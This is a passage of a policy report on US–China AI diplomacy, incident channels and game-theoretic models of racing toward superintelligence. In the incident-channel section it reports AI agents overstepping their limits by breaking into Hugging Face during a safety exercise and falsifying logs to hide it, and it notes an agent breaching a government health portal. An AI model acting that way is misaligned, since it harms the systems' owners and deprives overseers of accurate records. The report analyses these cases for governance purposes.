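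Supporters of racing can fairly cite all this, but it does little to show which of the two accounts is right. A country in second place has reason to reject a pause that would keep it there, whether it wants superintelligence or just a strong AI industry. Amodei also wanted to keep American chip controls and preserve the democracies' lead. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, says in Haber.ba's *Nova velika bitka SAD-a i Kine* that China is definitely not ready to slow down on terms set by American companies. His comment doesn't settle whether China would slow down on terms it had helped to write.

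Chinese institutions are at least willing to discuss the subject. In February, China Daily interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in *Superintelligence development* (2026), whose headline continues "Better slow than sorry". The same week as Guo's remarks, China published a new version of its AI safety framework, which for the first time covered the risk of AI improving itself.

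The most concrete proposal came at the end of September from Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to Chen Yixin's ministry. Choi's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* summarises it from a South China Morning Post report. Liu wanted the two countries to agree on a common vocabulary for AI risk before trying to write rules. They would need to agree on how much independent action by an AI counts as dangerous, which kinds of behaviour count as security incidents, and when rising risk means developers should slow or halt training.

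He opposed fixed red lines because the technology changes too fast, and suggested a response that becomes stricter as the danger grows. Neither country would have to share core technology or model parameters, and competition could continue or even intensify. He also wanted American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, since many of their best models are closed.

Liu asks when to halt training, not whether anyone ever should. A think tank so close to the security services would be unlikely to publish this if the leadership had ruled out any limit on training. But China gives up almost nothing by adopting a shared vocabulary, and Liu named no threshold at which a Chinese company would have to stop. A scholar's article also doesn't commit the government to anything.

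The evidence from 2026 suggests that China's government is more likely trying to catch up and stop depending on American technology than staking everything on superintelligence. This is only slightly reassuring for a country considering a ban, because Chinese AI founders would keep trying to build superintelligence and the government has shown no wish to stop them.

### How a belief in a race can start one

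Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. The prisoner's dilemma can't explain why, because in that game both sides race regardless. But suppose both governments fear losing control of AI so much that each would most prefer that both hold back. For example, each might get 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back.

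A government that puts the chance of its rival racing at *p* can then expect 4(1 − *p*) from holding back and 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p* from racing. Holding back is better only if *p* is below one third. If faulty intelligence or effective lobbying moves the estimate from 20 to 40 per cent, the government should start racing, even if its rival has no plan to race. The rival will notice the new laboratories and chip controls, raise its own estimate, and perhaps start racing too.

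Supporters of racing usually avoid this problem. As *counter considerations on ai arms races* observes, they more often claim that China would race anyway than argue that a race would be worth provoking. But China's leaders do respond to American actions. In his essay Chen complained that some countries used "national security" as a cover for restricting access to technology, and the government has answered American chip controls by promoting Chinese chips. Yet Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief could drive a race even if American politicians stopped talking about one.

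The atomic bomb is the best-known case of a race against a rival that was barely competing. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and refugee scientists reasonably feared that Germany would use it to make a bomb. In 1942 the German army concluded that a weapon was unlikely to be ready in time for the war and gave up control of the research. American investigators found papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 showing that Germany was far from having a bomb, but the Manhattan Project went on. Soviet spies had meanwhile reported on the Allied work, which helped persuade Stalin to start his own programme, so the fear of a German bomb helped start a real race with the Soviet Union.

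The "missile gap" was a mistake about how many missiles the Soviet Union had or would soon have. After it launched Sputnik in 1957, American analysts thought it might have as many as 500 long-range missiles within a few years. The air force had reason to believe the high figures, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Satellite photographs helped bring the official estimate down to between 10 and 25 by September 1961, fewer than the United States had. The Americans still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States.

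These cases show that a government can badly overestimate a rival, and that the programme it starts in response can continue after the mistake is discovered. They don't show that China is harmless. Germany did have a nuclear project, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the missile scare by boasting about weapons he didn't have. Governments also underestimate rivals. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month.

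## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

American and Chinese officials have talked about AI since November 2023. By early December 2026, both governments had put in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the two countries should hold a dialogue on AI and set up an incident channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described a fourth understanding, about the role of humans in other military decisions, but neither government has published it.

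The United States and China have no treaty on AI. They publish separate accounts after each meeting, so readers have to compare the two to learn what the leaders agreed.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) calls these the two countries' first high-level talks on the subject, and reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line. However, the two governments promised in writing only to hold talks. The American summary mentioned the risks of advanced AI systems without specifying them.

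The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, later said that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". They had some reason for suspicion, since Washington was already restricting China's supply of chips. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. The two sides set no date for a second round.

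Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this. It is a much smaller promise than keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes the accord. Command and control also includes warning sensors, communications and planning software. If an AI system analysed radar data and reported incoming missiles, and a president then ordered a launch, a human would still have made the decision.

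The United States gave up nothing in Lima, because it had announced the same policy for its own forces in 2022. China had not made the commitment publicly before. Sullivan called the accord "a breaking of the seal." He says that he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they didn't seem very interested.

### Beijing, May 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos alarmed both the US and Chinese governments, which led officials to quietly resume discussing an emergency channel by early May 2026.

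In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says the Chinese government at first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for denying China access. She says it then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. Beijing now had its own reason to want rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis, whereas in Geneva two years earlier the dangers of advanced AI had been an American topic.

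Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Afterwards China announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, but gave no date. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, published a week later by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the United States had issued no similar statement. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and poultry but not AI. Trump did tell reporters that he and Xi had talked about shared safety standards. His trade representative said that chip controls, which had taken over the Geneva talks, had not come up.

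### Washington, September 2026

The first session of the new dialogue took place during trade negotiations in the United States, shortly before Xi's state visit. China's commerce ministry said the session came under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva talks, but now Bessent was discussing AI with the same Chinese officials who were negotiating tariffs.

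On 24 September, a few hours before he met Xi, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is." WBJB's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026) quotes the rest of the post, in which he claimed that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Late the next night, his administration published a fact sheet with two new commitments on AI.

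The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the countries would establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

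China's version is the seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). It is almost identical to the American sentence, so officials had presumably negotiated the wording. But the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The Chinese text also puts the next exchange "in" November. It adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but does not link the memorandum to AI.

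Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear what would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Shortly before the fact sheet came out, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The fact sheet hardly changes that, since it sets out plans but no obligations that either side could be caught breaking.

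### What happened in Shenzhen?

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two countries expected to use the November meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his warning to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences.

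Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent described their agreement on AI in war to CNBC in more than one way, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and, in the same sentence, that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

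The first rule would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the last might allow drones to choose all their own targets once a general had ordered the attack. Bessent didn't say what makes an operation major, or whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved.

The Chinese account is much vaguer. Global Times (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It doesn't say that the presidents agreed to this, and it doesn't mention military decisions.

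That omission is weak evidence that Bessent was wrong, because the Chinese account left out many other subjects, including the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026). Bessent may also have heard a more specific promise than Xi meant to give. If Xi said only that humans should control AI, an American could take that as agreement about drones and missiles, and a Chinese official as a general principle.

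China reported one formal result, that the two sides would "map out an action plan" for their relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). China's foreign ministry gave no details or timetable. Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin also issued a declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought. Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026) does not list AI among the declaration's topics.

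It is unclear whether the promised November round of the AI dialogue took place. Bessent's published remarks and the Chinese account describe the presidents' conversation but mention no separate session of officials. That conversation may have been the round. When the White House promised another exchange by November, The Korea Times wrote that this probably meant the presidents' meeting. If so, there may have been little time to compare methods of testing models. Neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is working.

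### What does the incident channel still need?

A government can warn its rival only about incidents it knows of, and the company responsible may not realize at first that it caused one. VOA reported that in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese company, Washington could not have explained the attack for at least a week, and Beijing might have blamed American intelligence in the meantime.

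Paul Triolo, the consultant, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules only partly do this. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office since January 2026, but it usually allows them 15 days, which is far too slow for a hotline. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but that rule concerns damage to networks and would not clearly cover a laboratory whose model had escaped its controls without damaging anything.

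The two governments would then need to decide how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, which would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold would have each government regularly telling its main rival about the failings of its best models, while a high one might delay warnings until the victims already knew of the harm.

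Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Governments have good reason to report accidents, because a rival might otherwise mistake one for an attack. They will not report their own attacks, so the channel's messages about attacks would mostly be accusations, denials, or warnings about criminals who threaten both countries.

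The channel also needs people who can understand the messages. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions, and thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. An honest account of how a model broke out of a test would show the other side some of what that model can do. Each side must also be willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

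### How much do these commitments bind?

So far, the United States and China have agreed mostly to things they would have done anyway. Neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its own, and talking requires very little of them.

The understanding Bessent described could require the two countries to give up more. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an enemy does. A strict rule about human involvement would take away some of that speed. But neither country could check from outside whether the other was obeying the rule, because a missile launched by software looks much the same as one launched by an officer. Checking would require access to the other side's command systems, which no military would willingly give.

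The record therefore provides little evidence about whether China would keep a serious agreement. No violations are publicly known, but most would probably stay hidden. None of the texts limits how capable a model may become or how much compute a company may use. Bessent said in one interview that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military use and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Similarly, Trump said on 20 November that the two countries could work together on safeguards, but repeated his September line about winning, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

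The commitments don't restrict the use of AI for repression either, so Chinese police could use AI however they liked without breaking them. The two governments probably came closest to the subject when the United States complained in Geneva about China's misuse of AI, and the 2026 texts contain nothing similar.

Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, thinks the summits have served Xi's aim "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Chris McGuire, the former American official, said after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. Sisson is a little more hopeful and thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

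Some evidence supports her view. The Chinese dismissed the danger when it was hypothetical and returned to the subject after Mythos made it concrete, which suggests that a more frightening model or a serious accident could produce a more serious agreement. The talks have also become harder to disrupt. Chip controls took over the agenda in Geneva, but when a tougher American chip rule took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen, China objected to the rule and still hosted the meeting. Whether that lasts may depend on trade. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal among the threats to the détente, and the AI dialogue is now part of the same negotiations.

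### The G20 in Miami and the British plan

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the summit of the G20, a group of major economies. The summit is scheduled for 14 and 15 December at a golf resort owned by Trump's family, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). They still have to finish the tariff cuts, and no new AI agreement has been announced for the summit. AI is on the G20's agenda, but NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes the American theme as "pioneering innovation", alongside deregulation and abundant energy.

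Britain then takes over the G20 presidency, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to seek an international compact on AI. He told the United Nations in September that members would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. According to Mediafax's *Premierul britanic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea scăpa*, he set out four principles to a parliamentary committee on 30 November: humans should be able to control AI systems and step in when they go wrong, developers should be open about the risks, independent bodies should verify how developers manage those risks, and countries should find ways to share in the benefits.

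Independent verification would go further than anything Washington and Beijing have agreed. It is also the part that both have most reason to resist. Trump has already rejected what he calls globalist regulation. China objects because it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated three days after the Washington summit, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports.

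British officials know that they need both countries. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising Politico's reporting, says one person familiar with the government's discussions spoke of building something close to a "coalition of the willing". Burnham will probably start with private talks rather than make a big move in Miami, and aim for a deal at the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027. He told the committee that the world could not wait that long to act. HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* quotes the letter that alarmed him, in which Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

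## When does an agreement between rivals hold?

American and Chinese commitments on AI have so far required too little to show whether a serious agreement would last. Game theory can help identify what would have to be true for two governments that distrust each other to keep to a limit on AI development, but it can't predict whether they would.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that cheats while its rival complies gets a payoff called T, for temptation. If both comply, each gets R, and if both cheat, each gets P. A state that complies while its rival cheats gets S, the lowest payoff. The usual textbook values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In a single round, a state gets more by cheating whatever its rival does.

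### How quickly must cheating come to light?

Governments choose repeatedly, so one that cheats risks losing the benefits of future cooperation. Suppose each state decides every quarter (three months) whether to keep the agreement, and both race forever once one discovers the other cheating. Discovery takes *k* quarters, a delay called the *detection lag*. Let δ (delta) be the weight a government gives to next quarter's payoff relative to this quarter's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 100 next quarter is worth 90 now.

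A state that always complies gets R every quarter, for a total of R/(1 − δ). A cheat gets T for *k* quarters and P from then on, for a total of [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the textbook numbers, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.53 after six quarters and 0.48 after seven. The agreement can therefore hold if cheating is discovered within a year and a half, but not if discovery takes a quarter longer. Other payoffs give very different time limits.

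| Situation | T, R, P | Threshold | Longest lag at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook payoffs | 5, 3, 1 | 0.50 | 6 quarters |
| Cheating brings a much larger gain | 9, 3, 1 | 0.75 | 2 quarters |
| Cheating brings almost no gain | 3.1, 3, 1 | 0.05 | 28 quarters |
| An open race is worse for both | 5, 3, 0 | 0.40 | 8 quarters |

An incident channel is like the third row, where cheating would not be worthwhile even if a violation went unnoticed for seven years. A cap on development is more like the second row.

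The last row is less obvious. The more dangerous an open race is, the more a cheat stands to lose when the agreement collapses. When Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the catastrophic risks in their own example, they lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, leaving T at 4 and R at 3. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the longest tolerable lag grows from six quarters to ten.

Patience matters too. At δ = 0.8, the textbook agreement fails unless cheating comes to light within three quarters. A leader who expects to leave office soon, or who thinks the race is nearly over, will have a low δ. Xi Jinping faces no term limit and an American president does, so on this point the authoritarian government might be the more reliable partner. (A dictator who feared a coup next spring would not be.)

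The agreement may fail even when the condition is met. If each state expects the other to race, both will race, because complying alone is the worst outcome for either.

### What if the cheat wins first?

The calculation assumes that a government that discovers cheating can still respond effectively. *Breakout time* is how long a violator needs to gain an irreversible advantage. If one state can build superintelligence in four quarters and the other needs six to detect the violation, the punishment comes too late. The violator gets T for a year and then the winner's payoff, so as long as winning is better than joint restraint, cheating is the better choice at any value of δ.

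Real inspections catch cheating with some probability rather than after a fixed delay. With the textbook payoffs and δ = 0.9, a one-in-nine chance of catching a violation each quarter is just enough to make compliance the better choice. But if breakout takes a year, a state that cheats has a 62 per cent chance of achieving it before those inspectors catch the violation. Inspections that would be good enough for many other weapons could therefore be far too weak for AI.

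Responding also takes time. If breakout takes twelve months and a government learns of a rival's secret project after nine, it has three months to restart its own programme or credibly threaten sabotage.

The terms of the agreement affect how long breakout would take. If a treaty allowed everything short of superintelligence, both parties would always be close to breakout. A lower cap would leave a violator with more work to do in secret, though better algorithms would shorten that work under any fixed limit on compute. Nobody knows how long breakout would take, but people who expect an intelligence explosion should expect breakout to be fast.

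### When winning frightens the winner

The argument so far assumes that a state that cheats wants to win the race. If both governments think that the winner might lose control of its AI, T falls. Once T drops below R, the threshold in the formula is negative, and complying beats cheating however long cheating takes to detect, because a state would not want to race alone even in perfect secrecy.

Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story in Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a deer if everyone stays at his post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Each prefers a share of the deer, yet a hunter who expects the others to leave should leave too. The two governments described earlier, which might start racing because of faulty intelligence, are in a stag hunt.

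Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is one as well. They accept the usual assumptions of those who support racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. On these assumptions, they argue, a race could lead to war, cause a loss of control, or give whoever runs the AI so much power that the winning country's democracy ends. They conclude that both sides should prefer joint restraint to winning.

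In their example, each state gets 10 if both comply, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it complies alone. Let *q* be the chance that the rival complies. Complying is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so complying is better whenever *q* is above one ninth. So a government should keep such an agreement even if it thinks the rival is probably cheating. In the earlier stag hunt, it needed to be at least two-thirds sure that the rival would cooperate.

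That is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could hold even if verification is far from perfect. But the low threshold depends entirely on the figure of 10, which is an illustration, not an estimate.

They also describe a case in which a rational government would race. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, but a 20 per cent chance that China would build one if America did not. If Washington considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it should build its own. An agreement that brought the chance of China building one below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

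Superintelligence could threaten a dictator as well as a democracy, because the engineers or generals who controlled it could use it to remove him. Autocrats tend to think about such threats. A dictator may have little reason to worry about the danger to democracy itself, since he might regard more concentrated power as a benefit.

### What formal models of the race find

*The Manhattan Trap* offers one table of payoffs. A few researchers have built fuller models, and the results depend heavily on which actions the modellers let states take.

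*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the oldest of these models, describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, with no way to agree to stop. Chance gives each team a capability level between 0 and a maximum, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with a probability of one minus the team's safety level.

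A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team succeeds. With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster when the maximum capability is 1, which means that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest.

| What teams know about capabilities | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
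|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% |

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are no guide to the actual risk. The more useful finding is that disaster becomes more likely as enmity rises, and fear of AI-powered repression is a reason for enmity. In this model, a democracy takes the greatest risks to prevent a Chinese victory when it believes that such a victory would be as bad as a catastrophe.

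In the model, knowing how capable each team is also makes the race more dangerous. Inspections could therefore add to the danger if they revealed a state's capabilities. But inspectors mainly need to know whether the state is keeping its promise, and a well-designed inspection might reveal that without showing how good its researchers are.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models two equal countries that choose between normal and accelerated development. Exactly one of them is certain to get AGI. If the gain from being first exceeds the perceived risk of accelerating, both tend to accelerate. If the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Because the countries can cooperate but cannot abstain, the model is more relevant to agreements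 about safety standards than to a ban. Another RAND author, Root (2026), suggests in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding accumulating risks such as misuse to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents the model closest to the question of a ban. In the model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. Racing raises a state's chance of beating a rival that has paused, but it carries a 15 per cent risk of losing control, a figure the modellers base on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1. Losing control harms both states equally, by an amount C that may be much more than 1.

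For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give two thresholds for C, which measures how bad losing control would be relative to the value of winning. If C is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9 each pauses even if the other races. If the loser would keep 30 per cent of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. So even in a winner-takes-all contest, a government would only have to consider losing control somewhat worse than winning is good to prefer a mutual pause.

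The results are less comforting when one state is ahead. For some values of C, the leader pauses and the follower races, hoping to overtake. A leader that holds back because it takes the danger seriously could then encourage its rival to race.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In its model, someone still wins after both states pause, but does so safely, so the model fits a delay for safety research better than a permanent ban.

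Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would raise the C they act on. Their evidence includes open letters, American polls, the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Public alarm may be growing, but the people who would sign a treaty do not necessarily share it.

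### Promises about future power

Even if nobody cheats, an agreement can fail because power is about to shift. Suppose two equally strong states dispute something worth 100, and a war would do damage worth 10 to each. Each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting now, so both do better with an even split, which gives them 50. Now suppose one of them will have powerful AI next year, and with it a 90 per cent chance of winning a war. Its rival could then expect only 10 − 10 = 0 from fighting and would have to accept almost any terms. The rival therefore has a reason to fight now, even though an even split that lasted would be better for both than war now.

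The rising state can promise to keep to the agreed split, but once it is strong, nothing will force it to keep that promise. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*, and James Fearon's 1995 article on the causes of war is the classic treatment. If power shifts slowly, the rising state may have time to make concessions that persuade its rival to be patient, but an intelligence explosion might not leave enough time for that.

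A cap on AI development would reduce the problem by keeping the balance of power roughly where it is. The problem is worst under proposals for one country to build superintelligence first and share the benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a preventive war is especially plausible if the leading country can't credibly promise not to use AGI for domination. Rendall and colleagues mention a more hopeful possibility, that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, but the weaker country would still have to trust the AGI.

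### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspections can expose secret cheating, but they may also reveal where a state's defences are weak. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this risk explains why states seldom agree to arms limits with inspections, even though the world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. A workable deal has to be transparent enough to expose violations but not so transparent that it helps the other side win a war, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

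Iraq after the Gulf War is their starkest example. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the inspections would help the United States overthrow it, not because it had weapons to hide. The obstruction left other governments unconvinced that the weapons programmes had ended, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Any state might fear spies among the inspectors, but a government that can't survive an election may worry more than most about what they would learn.

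How hard it is to check compliance with an AI agreement depends on what the agreement limits. Rules on military decisions are among the hardest to check, but Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about limits on superintelligence. They argue that ordinary AI will be everywhere in the economy and the armed forces, but a superintelligence project would need unusually large data centres that look different from civilian ones, and a state could keep its military computing elsewhere. They concede that this would change if developers learned to train across many sites or with far less compute. A more immediate difficulty is that companies use large data centres to train and run commercial models, whose secrets they would not want to show a competitor.

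In a 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and political unrest can make agreements possible by creating uncertainty about what a rival will do. States that had expected to be deceived may then take a calculated risk on a deal with intensive inspections.

### Does a decisive prize defeat any agreement?

Many people who think no AI agreement would hold assume that whoever wins the AI race will gain decisive power over everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't", in a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a blunter version: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." If that is right, a government that discovers a violation even a day too late has already lost, and no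 rational government would rely on inspectors.

A small lead in AI may not be enough to dominate a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A state that cheated on an agreement would then have to build a large lead in secret. It would also have to keep its models from being stolen, which AI companies can't yet do against a determined state. Their security is usually rated two or three on a five-level scale, where five means keeping out the most capable governments. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that countermeasures could preserve nuclear deterrence even against superintelligence. If so, the loser of the race could still resist domination.

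Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and argue that this makes it dangerous to pursue. A nuclear-armed rival that saw complete defeat coming might attack the data centres first. The leader could avoid this only if its rival did not understand what superintelligence means, was deceived about how close the project was, or believed it could still win. If the rival did not understand, there would be no race. Deception is unlikely to work for a project of that size, and if the rival believed it could still win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

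Their best argument is that the prize is decisive only if AI improves too fast for anyone to catch up, which would also leave the builder the least time to learn how to control it. Anyone who expects a very quick breakout should therefore also expect it to be very risky, which lowers T. But if AI would also speed up safety research, as supporters of racing argue, T stays high and the objection stands.

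The threat of a good reply to a violation only helps if both governments believe it. If one government thinks superintelligence would be easy to control and the other is terrified of it, the first would see a gain in racing, and the second may be unable to make a convincing threat to race in response. Americans usually assume that the confident government would be China's. But the warning in *Qiushi* sounded much more frightened than Trump's talk of winning, though public statements are a poor guide to what leaders privately believe.

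## Have authoritarian states kept their past agreements?

Authoritarian governments have kept some agreements and cheated on others. In the worst known case, the Soviet Union secretly built a vast biological weapons programme in the 1970s and 1980s while belonging to a treaty that banned such weapons. China's record is more mixed, and outsiders know of no Chinese violation on that scale.

### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

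President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. Britain had already proposed a treaty, and its draft banned weapons research and included a system of verification. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to a presentation on the Soviet programme from the University of Maryland (2019). The resulting Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors.

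Soviet leaders had decided to expand their biological weapons programme by about 1971, before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how scientists persuaded them to use genetic engineering to make plague, smallpox and other diseases deadlier or harder to treat. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian drug organisation. Alibek (1999), once its second-in-command, told the US Congress in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities. By his account, Biopreparat made up just over half of the programme.

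Most employees officially did not know what they were working on. Biopreparat's institutes had one cover story about civilian research and a second, for more trusted staff, about defence against germ attacks. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, only 30 of 4,200 staff had clearance to know that the work was offensive. (One of the programme's scientists thought that only a child could have failed to guess.)

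Western governments suspected a secret Soviet biological weapons programme after an anthrax outbreak in 1979 killed at least 60 people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Moscow blamed tainted meat. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to examine the evidence of a leak, and he was sceptical. He confirmed the leak only after visiting the city in the 1990s. The breakthrough came in 1989, when the institute director Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

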